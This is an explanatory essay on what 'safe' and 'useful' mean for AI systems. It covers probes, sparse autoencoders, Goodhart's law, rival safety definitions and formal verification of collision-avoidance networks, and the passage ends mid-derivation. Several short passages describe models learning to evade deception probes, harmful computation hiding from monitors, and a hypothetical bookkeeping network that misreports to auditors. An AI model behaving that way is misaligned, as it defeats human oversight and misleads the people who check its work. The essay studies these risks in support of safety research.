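# Operational definitions of "useful" and "safe" for AI systems, and the step from model internals to safety claims

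## What an operational definition is, and why a safety claim about a network needs one

An operational definition names a procedure for deciding whether something has a property. For example, a liquid counts as acidic if it turns litmus paper red. Developers and regulators constantly use the words "safe" and "useful" for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but neither word has an operational definition that everyone accepts. This gap matters more now that interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internals, has tools for reading information from a network and altering its computation as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, observes that many studies assume such understanding makes systems safer, and calls the assumption largely untested. Better tools alone can't test it, because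 researchers also need an independent way to tell which systems are safe to find out whether an internal measurement predicts safety.

### What there is to measure inside a network

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit is the artificial neuron. A neuron with two inputs might multiply the first by 2 and the second by −1, add the results, and replace any negative total with zero. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which becomes 0. The multipliers 2 and −1 are weights, which stay fixed after training, and the outputs 5 and 0 are activations, which depend on the input. A large network has billions of weights arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs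 a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a set of examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers can inspect every weight, but they cannot understand the network from several billion numbers alone, so they rely on a few instruments.

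The oldest of these is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher might record the activations on a thousand sentences about the past and a thousand about the present, then fit a rule such as "if this weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold, the sentence is about the past". If the rule also works on new sentences, information about tense is present where the activations were recorded. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, because probes, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, detect correlations and not causal variables.

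A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept. Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for features in combinations of neurons. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of such combinations and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries. These entries can differ from the concepts the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a network that stores four kinds of object (blue squares, red squares, blue circles, red circles) and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn one entry per kind of object, because then only one entry is active at a time instead of two. Those entries describe the activations well, but the network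 computes with colour and shape.

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. One small network, trained to do addition on a clock face, used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves and is not how people normally add. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case where people understood the method only in retrospect.

Causal interventions test whether a component affects a network's output. Ablation switches the component off, and activation patching copies its activations from one run of the network into another. If the output changes, the component has a causal effect on it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many studies for stopping once they have located a component, without working out what it does. It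 gives the example of a GPT language model in which locating a fact in particular layers did not mean that intervening on those layers would successfully edit the fact.

### Temperature, before and after thermometers

All of these are measurements, and the early history of the thermometer is an instructive example. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch. The first thermometers replaced the hand with a column of liquid, but they had no common scale. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, opens with Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman graduated his thermometers by a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". An obvious remedy was to pick fixed points such as freezing and boiling, but when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, the best thermometers still differed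 by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

If the fixed points hold, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water agree at 0 and 100 degrees because their makers calibrate them at those points. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To decide which reading is correct, we need the law relating the height of each column to temperature, but we can't test that law without already knowing the temperature.

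Jean-André De Luc tried in 1772 to break the circle by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Mercury came closest. When he calculated 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and a water thermometer read 19.2. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each further degree, which John Dalton and others rejected. In results published in 1847, Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since two made with different glass read 360.5 and 354 degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other over the whole range in NYU's table. This agreement rules out one way of being wrong without relying on any theory of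 heat, though it does not prove that air gives the true temperature.

The physicist Percy Bridgman developed this sort of care into a philosophy. His laboratory produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to invent a new way to measure pressure before he could say what he had reached. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces what became of the idea. Half of it has lasted, namely that a concept does not automatically extend beyond the conditions in which someone first defined it. Measuring a goalpost with a tape and measuring the distance to a star are different procedures, and we are justified in using one word for both only if they agree where both apply.

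The other half, that the procedure is the whole meaning, would make every procedure correct by definition, so nobody could ask whether a procedure is a good one, yet people do ask. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger in his rats as time since the last feeding. That definition is easy to apply, but a sick rat might go a day without food and not be hungry. By the 1950s psychologists had the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after, the "construct".

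The same question applies to AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare language models. They found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks covered and how they were scored, which undermine the claims based on them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares safety with temperature, arguing that temperature readings are comparable because the scale has physical anchors, while the safety construct is still under-specified. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a rough counterpart to Regnault's test, a comparison of how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. Benchmarks with the same capability label tended to produce similar rankings, but among those labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias", the correlation between two rankings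 was often around zero or negative. Some of these benchmarks may measure what their label describes, but they cannot all do so.

### The route from a measurement to "safe"

An argument from a network's internals to a conclusion about its safety involves four claims. Suppose a company wants to offer a language model as a homework helper for children.

1. Measurement: a probe at one layer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
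2. Computation: the network represents harmfulness at that layer and uses it to decide whether to refuse.
3. Behaviour: the network will refuse harmful requests that nobody has tried yet, including ones in other languages or in disguise.
4. Safety: the network is safe as a homework helper for children.

Working out a network's computation from measurements is difficult technical work, usually done through interventions. Barez and colleagues note that several different mechanisms can explain one behaviour, each consistent with the causal evidence. They also describe a problem with a popular method, in which researchers study a simpler stand-in trained to imitate the network. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal routes, so finding no circuit for deception in the stand-in does not show that the original network has none.

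Getting from computation to behaviour is also technical, because it requires working out how a mechanism performs outside the conditions in which researchers studied it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a network can do very well on holiday photographs, but a researcher who had found the finger-detecting mechanism could predict before any test that the network would probably struggle with a fish in the sea. Interpretability is most useful when it allows this kind of prediction.

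The last step, from showing how a model behaves to calling it safe, requires a definition. Suppose the company proves that its model refuses every harmful request. The model might still give the wrong dose for a common painkiller, or do a child's homework so thoroughly that the child learns nothing. A researcher couldn't discover from the weights whether either of these counts against safety, usefulness, or neither. Somebody has to say what "safe" covers here, and for whom. (Some people hold that only a model in a setting can be safe, never a model by itself.) Developers increasingly write out the whole argument as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. That document has to contain a definition of "safe", whether or not its writers notice.

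The first step, training the probe, also requires a definition of "harmful", because someone has to sort the example requests into harmful and harmless. If they used a crude rule, such as counting any mention of a weapon as harmful, the probe has learned to detect mentions of weapons, and the mistake carries through to every later step.

### A classifier with nothing left to explain

A safety claim about a network needs an operational definition even if we understand the network completely. In a comment under *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader argues that however much we know about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, we know nothing about its safety unless we know what A and B are.

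Suppose the neuron from earlier, which computes twice the first input minus the second, is the whole network, and that a positive result means "A" and anything else means "B". Anyone can work out its answer to every possible input, so there is nothing more to measure or to learn about its computation or behaviour.

The network's inputs could be the sugar and acid content of an apple, with A meaning a dessert apple and B a cooking apple. If the network makes a mistake, someone bites into a sour apple. The inputs could instead be the diameter of a bolt and the length of its longest crack, both in millimetres, with A meaning "fit it to the aircraft". With the same weights, the network would then output A for any bolt whose crack is shorter than twice its diameter.

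Once these meanings are fixed, we can write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the bolts, the specification might be that no bolt with a crack longer than 1 millimetre receives an A. A bolt 8 millimetres across with a 5-millimetre crack scores 16 − 5 = 11, which is positive, so the network approves it and breaks the specification. Knowing all the weights let us check this with simple arithmetic, but only after we had a specification to check.

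Even the specification leaves out which inputs the network will receive. If an X-ray machine upstream throws away every cracked bolt, the bad case never reaches the network, and the same weights with the same meanings do no harm. The comment also points out that identical weights can be safe on one range of inputs and unsafe on another. It adds a worry about omissions. Suppose rust matters as much as cracks do. The network has no input for rust, so no study of its internals will find a faulty rust detector. Finding the omission requires a list of what the network should detect.

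In a survey, Barez and colleagues, who build and use interpretability tools, reach the same conclusion by considering real systems. Interpretability methods can steer a model's outputs, edit facts it has stored, and trace the circuits it uses to refuse requests. In their section on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, they write that understanding refusal circuits makes it possible to audit and alter refusal. That understanding does not show what the model should value, or whether its behaviour reflects human intent. Researchers mostly use other methods for that, such as training on human ratings or on a written set of principles. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question how interpretability and these methods might support each other.

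### What a definition has to survive

An operational definition must meet three requirements to support the final step from model internals to a safety claim. There must be a procedure for applying it, since otherwise it can't settle whether a network is safe. It must capture what people mean by "safe", a requirement called construct validity. It must also continue to capture that meaning when training, or the system itself, optimises hard for whatever satisfies the definition.

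That last demand hardly matters in thermometry, because mercury does not respond to what the person reading the scale wants to see. AI training adjusts a system until it scores well, which is closer to a child holding the thermometer against a lamp to get a day off school.

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy when it becomes the target of optimisation. John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, and it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and it made lumps of steel. Both measures had presumably tracked useful output well enough before they became targets.

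Wentworth then considers the simplest plan for building a well-behaved AI, in which people label outcomes good or bad and training pushes the system towards the good ones. He thinks it can fail in two ways. People sometimes label bad things good, so the system learns to produce what looks good to them. Even if the labels are perfect, the system may learn a different target that happened to match them during training, and keep pursuing it in new situations where the two no longer match. In both cases the early results look fine, but the gap between what the system pursues and what is actually good matters once the system optimises hard.

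Wentworth's post mainly argues against the common conclusion that every measure eventually fails. It relies on an example from security engineering, in which engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal one, but this is a proxy that a clever eavesdropper can get around. If the internal signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the leak is Y = X², the correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. A higher-order statistic reveals the link. The average of X²Y minus the product of the averages of X² and Y is 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9, whereas independent signals would give zero.

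The alternative is to require zero mutual information. This quantity is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and it equals zero only when the two signals are statistically independent. In the example it comes to about 0.92 bits, so the device fails the test, as it should. If a device passes, no amount of ingenuity will extract the internal signal from the radio signal alone. Wentworth calls a formulation of this strength a "True Name". He wants True Names for ideas such as goal and optimisation, partly so that researchers could inspect a trained network directly and see whether it contains a goal its makers did not intend.

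The example drew good objections, including that no finite set of recordings can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that approximation does little harm. If a proxy stays within ε of the true value for every option, then the option that scores best on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the truly best option. Its true value is at least its proxy score minus ε, its proxy score is at least that of the truly best option, and the truly best option's proxy score is at least its true value minus ε. Goodhart's law can do serious damage only if the proxy is far from the true value in some region, and strong optimisation is very good at finding such regions.

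A second, deeper objection is that a device can meet the definition and still leak its secret if engineers apply the definition to too little of what an eavesdropper can observe. Suppose a secret bit and a bit of the device's power use are two independent coin flips, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when they differ. The radio signal alone carries no information about the secret, so the device meets the definition if engineers consider only the signal. But an eavesdropper who also watches the power meter can work out the secret.

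The argument shows that some concepts have definitions that withstand optimisation, within stated limits. It gives much less reason to think that "safe" is one of them, and human values may be too messy to have a neat formulation. Wentworth does not claim that such definitions are always necessary. Markets produced decent nails long before economists had a mathematics of markets, and one-time pads, a form of encryption, were intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. He worries about relying on such luck because people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and because the AI failures he has in mind look like successes at first. He proposes a stringent check for any candidate definition, which is to show by proof and by experiment that systems meeting it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

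Internal measurements have this problem too. Barez and colleagues warn that once developers deploy or publish an interpretability method, sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in forms that resist it. A probe that detects deception accurately today could stop doing so after training that rewards the model when the probe detects nothing.

### Four questions for any such argument

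A connecting premise is the assumption that links a measured fact about a network's internals to a claim about its safety or usefulness. People usually leave it unstated. Four questions help identify it.

1. How do the researchers define the property?
2. What do they inspect in the network?
3. What claim do they say follows?
4. Which connecting premise do they assume without showing it?

Someone using a mercury thermometer in 1800 inspected the height of the column and claimed that a bath was at 50 degrees. The property was the degree of heat between freezing and boiling, and the step from height to temperature depended on the premise that mercury expands evenly.

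## Rival definitions of a safe and useful AI system

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about which topics belong to AI safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) limits the term to technical ways of preventing large-scale harm. This excludes much of the harm from AI-assisted mass surveillance, because technical means alone can't prevent it. The most developed definitions come from a philosopher, an institute that fears human extinction, and the engineers who assess aircraft and medical devices. People who adopt different definitions will look for different things in a network's weights.

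### Getting the benefits without losing control

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, people fail to correct them, and the systems become the dominant actors on the planet. The second goal is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task. He pairs the goals because pursuing the benefits can cause the loss of control.

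Carlsmith adds two conditions before he calls the problem solved, because people might reach both goals without building superintelligent agents, for example with narrower tools. The first, creation, is that someone builds such agents. The second, elicitation, is that people can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities, getting the performance an agent would give if it were trying its best to do the task as intended. People have "avoided" the problem if nobody builds such an agent, and "handled" it without solving it if they can trust one only with mathematics research in a sealed environment.

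This definition is weaker than it sounds. Access to a cancer cure counts even if nobody uses it. The problem can count as solved even if another developer's rogue system is already loose and about to cause a catastrophe. The AI also doesn't have to share human values completely, since Carlsmith thinks that much of the safety may come from limits on a system's options and from motives such as an unwillingness to lie.

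Elicitation is the part that researchers could most plausibly study inside a network. It compares what the network can do with what it does, so computing a correct answer and then outputting a worse one would count as a failure of elicitation. Loss of control is harder to study this way, because Carlsmith calls an AI rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended the power-seeking. He says that an AI has not gone rogue if a doomsday cult deliberately built it to destroy the world. If a careless company accidentally produced an AI with exactly the same weights, that AI would be rogue by his definition, even though no inspection could tell the two networks apart.

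A researcher could drop the word "rogue" and look for mechanisms behind the behaviours on Carlsmith's list, such as resisting shutdown or misreporting safety-relevant facts. Even then, the definition doesn't specify the AI's motives. A network with alarming motives meets the definition if people can still use it safely, and one with decent motives might not meet it in a world where people have given it control of the army. To draw a safety claim from the mechanisms found in the network, the researcher has to assume that they would decide the outcome in the world where people deploy it.

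### Better than even odds

People in the tradition around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, follow its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling a highly capable AI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. They add that the system must be able to carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive task that ends the period in which somebody else's AI could destroy the world. Without that condition, an unplugged computer would count as safe, and so would the chatbots that existed when they proposed the definition. They want justified belief, but not proof, that a system this powerful will not kill everyone, and they doubt that anyone will manage to prove much about such systems.

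The choice of 50% rests on an analogy with randomised computation. If a procedure gives the right answer 51% of the time, someone can run it 10,001 times independently, take the majority answer, and be right about 98% of the time. The hard part is doing slightly better than chance. The claim is that, similarly, anyone who can bring the risk from a decisive system down to 50% has probably solved most of the problem and should find it fairly easy to reduce it much further. The analogy is loose because nobody can deploy a lethal AI repeatedly and take the majority outcome.

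A chance of this kind depends on what people know about the network, and two researchers with different evidence can reasonably disagree about the same weights. Internal measurements can still shift the odds. Suppose a researcher starts out 90% sure that a network would be lethal, and a search of its activations for dangerous goals finds nothing. If such searches come up empty for 95% of harmless networks and 50% of lethal ones, the chance that this one is lethal becomes

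0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83,

which is still far over the bar. If only 5% of lethal networks passed the search, the result would be about 0.32, and the network would count as safe. So everything depends on how often a lethal network would pass, and nobody has a stock of lethal networks to measure that on.

### Acceptable risk, somewhere in particular

Safety engineers call a system safe if its risk is acceptable for a specific application in a defined operating environment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. They trace it back to basic faults, perhaps a sticking valve or a failed resistor, and add controls such as backup components until no single fault can cause the hazard and the remaining risk is acceptable.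 More recently, they have also begun to check whether a system is safe when it works as designed. This matters for self-driving cars, which can work as designed and still get into a situation that nobody foresaw.

They use a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home it might handle frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

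Some standards let engineers assess a component without knowing its use, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on such an assessment of a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might put one motor on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

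McDermid and colleagues call all this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is the work of companies that build general-purpose models. These companies mostly assess what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, without considering a particular use. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in upstream tests, attackers have gotten past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues do not call those models unacceptable, because that depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

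If a model wrongly complies with one attack in five, and the target is one harmful outcome per million attacks, the safeguards around the model must stop all but one in 200,000 of the attacks that get past it. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently of each other. If the filter that checks the model's answers was trained on the same data as the model, a phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other, which engineers call a common mode failure.

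Researchers in this tradition have good reasons to study model internals. Analysts need to see the design to do downstream analysis, and McDermid and colleagues question how much it proves when a team fails to draw out a dangerous ability from a model nobody understands. A researcher might look for the mechanism behind a known type of failure, or for a weakness that a model and its filter share. But the list of hazards determines which mechanisms matter, and engineers can only write that list by studying the place where the system will be used, such as a care home or a factory. The people affected, or a regulator acting for them, must also decide what counts as "acceptable".

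### Whether a model can be safe at all

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no meaningful answer without a specified context. They focus mainly on misuse and use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a fake email to get someone to open a malicious link or attachment.

Suppose a user asks a model for an email telling an accountant that a deadline on her project is urgent and asking her to open the attached file. Whether the email is part of an attack depends on the attachment, which the model never sees. The attacker doesn't need a trick to get past the model's safeguards, because the request looks just like one from a colleague with a real deadline. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. If it tries to guess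 which requests are malicious, it will refuse some honest users and help some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

This argument is hard to counter when the harm depends on a fact the model never receives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and proposes giving answers that could be used for harm only to verified users. That would help, but safety would then depend on the identity check as well as the network.

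Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They want developers to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally put non-consensual intimate images in the same category, then corrected themselves after a reader's comment, because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

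In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system around it or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they too want some refusals trained into models. But the best place to intervene is a separate question from what safety is a property of. Changing a model can make its use safer without making safety a property of the model.

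Harms that start with the network itself make a better case for model-level safety. For example, a bookkeeping network might report that the accounts balance whenever an audit seems unlikely, even though its activations carry the information that they don't. The phishing argument doesn't apply here, because nobody has withheld a crucial fact from the network. It would have a standing disposition to deceive even while stored unused on a disk, just as a glass is fragile even in a padded box. Researchers could in principle find the mechanism responsible.

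Inability similarly carries over between contexts. A network that can't write working code won't write a working attack program for anyone, at least until someone trains it further or connects it to other tools.

Both of these are facts about the weights together with the program that runs them, because, as *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* points out, the weights mean something only within an architecture. Neither fact alone establishes whether a network is safe, because that also depends on the context in which it is used. A disposition to mislead opponents, for example, is harmless in a network that only plays poker. But the claim that a network "deceives under these conditions" can be true or false before anyone has chosen a use for it.

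### A metal rod with no rating

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, thinks most talk of safe models is premature for a more basic reason. Engineers verify a system by checking it against requirements, so the requirements must exist and the system must be able to fail them. For example, a manufacturer might rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range. Testers can then load the rod and see whether it stays within those limits. The rod may pass for one application and fail for another.

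Language models have no such rating. Testers who attack a model before release check it for many known kinds of failure, but nobody has stated in advance which results would make the model fail, or where customers must not use it. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what it is safe for, verified that against a relevant standard, and told people not to use it for anything else. He rejects calling a model that hasn't met these conditions "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use".

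One objection uses his own example of a rod that meets the safety standard for a car part. If nobody had ever written the standard, the rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe. Fitting an unrated rod would be foolish, but that is a criticism of the person who fits it. Passing a standard also means something only if the standard is reasonable, and any attempt to define "reasonable" ends either in common sense or in an enormous project of formalising everything.

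The objection is right about rods. An absent standard can't weaken steel, and "nobody has shown that this is safe" is a different claim from "this is unsafe". But the objection works because everybody already agrees that a rod has failed when it snaps or bends and the car crashes. People still disagree about whether a homework helper fails when it does the child's homework. Until somebody settles that, there is no fact about the model's safety for a test to reveal, whereas a rod already has a strength that a test can measure. Manheim's conclusion is too strong for failures that everyone recognises, such as giving a child a lethal dose of painkillers, and about right for the rest.

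### Typical inputs and worst inputs

"Useful" and "secure" come apart because they concern different inputs. A system is useful if it does well on what people normally ask of it. If D is the distribution of normal requests and s(x) is the quality of the response to request x, then usefulness is roughly an average,

E[s(x)] for x drawn from D.

A system is secure if it does acceptably on everything an adversary could send. If A is the set of those inputs, the relevant quantity is

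min s(x) over all x in A.

Suppose a network responds well to all but one in ten million possible requests, and each response scores 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The average score over all the requests is 0.9999999, and the minimum is 0. A customer who sends requests at random would need ten million, on average, to encounter a failure. An attacker who can search for a failure only has to find it once. Repeated attempts help even an attacker who has no search method. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

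*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers separate alignment, which often depends on preferences and context, from capability control, which sets hard limits that must hold even when someone tries to get around them. The paper recommends combining controls on the training data, on the weights or activations, and on the deployed system, because each kind fails in different ways.

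*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an online essay, applies the distinction to interpretability by comparing a neural network to a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. The staff start watching one office block, block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. They get more useful work out of the prisoners, but any who were digging a tunnel there move to block 18. Similarly, the essay argues, a harmful computation could still be in whatever part of the network nobody understands yet. Understanding a bit more of the network makes it easier to train for good work, but doesn't necessarily make the network more secure.

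The essay contrasts this outlook with a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that one would have to be rather incompetent not to have a mechanism for adding new terms to a system's objective once bad behaviour appears. Correcting faults as they appear is a sensible way to deal with accidents, but it may come too late against a capable adversary, because an intruder is already inside a government's computers by the time the government notices the break-in.

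Rohin Shah, whose earlier comments prompted the essay, replied that people may never have to defend themselves against an AI much more powerful than they are. If capabilities rise gradually, people could solve the problem for each small increase and use the resulting systems to help design the next ones. They would still need detectors with very low failure rates, because one missed failure could turn into an adversary. But the detectors wouldn't face a powerful adversary already working against them. Shah said his whole reply assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic about a sudden jump.

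To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one request in a million, a tester needs about three million random requests without a failure, since (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of three million is about 0.05. Those tests cover only requests like the ones in the sample. No amount of sampling establishes a minimum over every possible input, and this is the strongest reason to want an argument from the system's internals. If researchers understood the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour, they might show that no permitted input can trigger it. They would also have to show that no other mechanism in the network produces the same behaviour.

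### What anyone can currently guarantee

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report adds that they cannot yet provide such assurances that a system will complete its tasks correctly, so the gap affects usefulness as well as safety.

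They also find that AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some frameworks do contain numbers. For instance, the company Magic set thresholds on capability benchmarks, and a score above the threshold calls for further tests and protections, or a halt to development. But benchmark scores measure what a model can do rather than how often it will cause harm, which an aviation engineer would want to know.

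Bengio and colleagues discuss two ways to get stronger assurances. Researchers can study a model's internal computations to identify risks or to support an argument that the model is safe. Early demonstrations include one in which such tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviours, but these methods are not yet common or known to be competitive with other kinds of evaluation. Researchers can also prove mathematically that a model satisfies certain conditions. These proofs assume that the test setting matches the setting of use, nobody has tried them against many types of adversary, and they don't currently scale to large models. Experts disagree considerably about how promising both approaches are.

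*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, suggests that quantitative bounds on a system's behaviour could one day provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but describes current methods as neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. Several of the proofs it discusses would cover the code an AI writes, the software that connects it to its tools, and the measures that contain it, rather than a network's weights.

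## Written specifications, from a collision-avoidance network to guaranteed safe AI

Engineers have proved that some neural networks meet a written specification on every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. The best-known example is a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm of the same name to check ten properties of these networks.

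### Ten properties of an aircraft adviser

The collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified flight hardware. Its developers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. At each moment, the system selects one of these networks based on its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

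The chosen network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder") in feet, the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's own, and the drone's speed v_own and the intruder's speed v_int in feet per second. Both angles are in radians. The network outputs five scores, one for each piece of advice it can give: "clear of conflict", which means that the drone can hold its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It gives the advice with the lowest score. The network has about 13,000 weights and six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, each of which replaces a negative total with zero.

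Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and angles vary continuously, so no number of simulations covers them all. A specification can. One of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}.

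In other words, at least one of the turns must score better than "clear of conflict". (A heading of 3.10 is nearly π, so the intruder is pointing the opposite way to the drone.)

The algorithm looks for a counterexample, an input within the stated range on which the network breaks the rule. If it eliminates every possibility, the network follows the rule throughout that range. For the head-on rule, it found no counterexample in any of the 42 networks to which the rule applied, taking about 11 minutes per network. Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, each testing one rule on one network. They proved that the rule held in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36, and ran out of time in 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing.

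The algorithm returned 36 counterexamples, but these didn't settle whether the networks were unsafe. People decided that one rule was too strict and that one network was wrong. The rule, which was broken in 35 of the cases, was that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues report this as acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even if that advice was to turn. In the remaining case, a network's output differed from the original table, and the plan was to retrain it.

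The rules that hold are also not directly about collisions. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A drone making a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. So the aircraft could collide even if the network satisfies the rule, if its earlier advice had let them get that close. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

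Three of the four questions from the first section have unusually good answers in this case. The property is a list of inequalities, the algorithm accounts for every weight, and the claim covers every input in the range. The connecting premise is that a network with these properties keeps the drone safe in flight. Safe flight also requires sensors that measure distances correctly and a drone that turns as commanded.

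### How a proof covers every input

The basic method works on a network small enough to check by hand. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, with one hidden neuron and one output:

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = 1 − h.

Suppose the specification is that y is never negative. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Replacing negative values with zero puts h between 0 and 1, so y also lies between 0 and 1. The specification therefore holds for infinitely many inputs.

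This method of passing ranges forward can fail even when the property is true. Change the output to y = 1 − h − x₂. Since h and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, the ranges show only that y is between −1 and 1. The problem is that the calculation treats h and x₂ as if both could be 1 at once, when in fact a large x₂ forces h to be small. We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h = x₁ − x₂, so y = 1 − x₁, which is at least 0.
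- If x₁ < x₂, then h = 0, so y = 1 − x₂, which is also at least 0.

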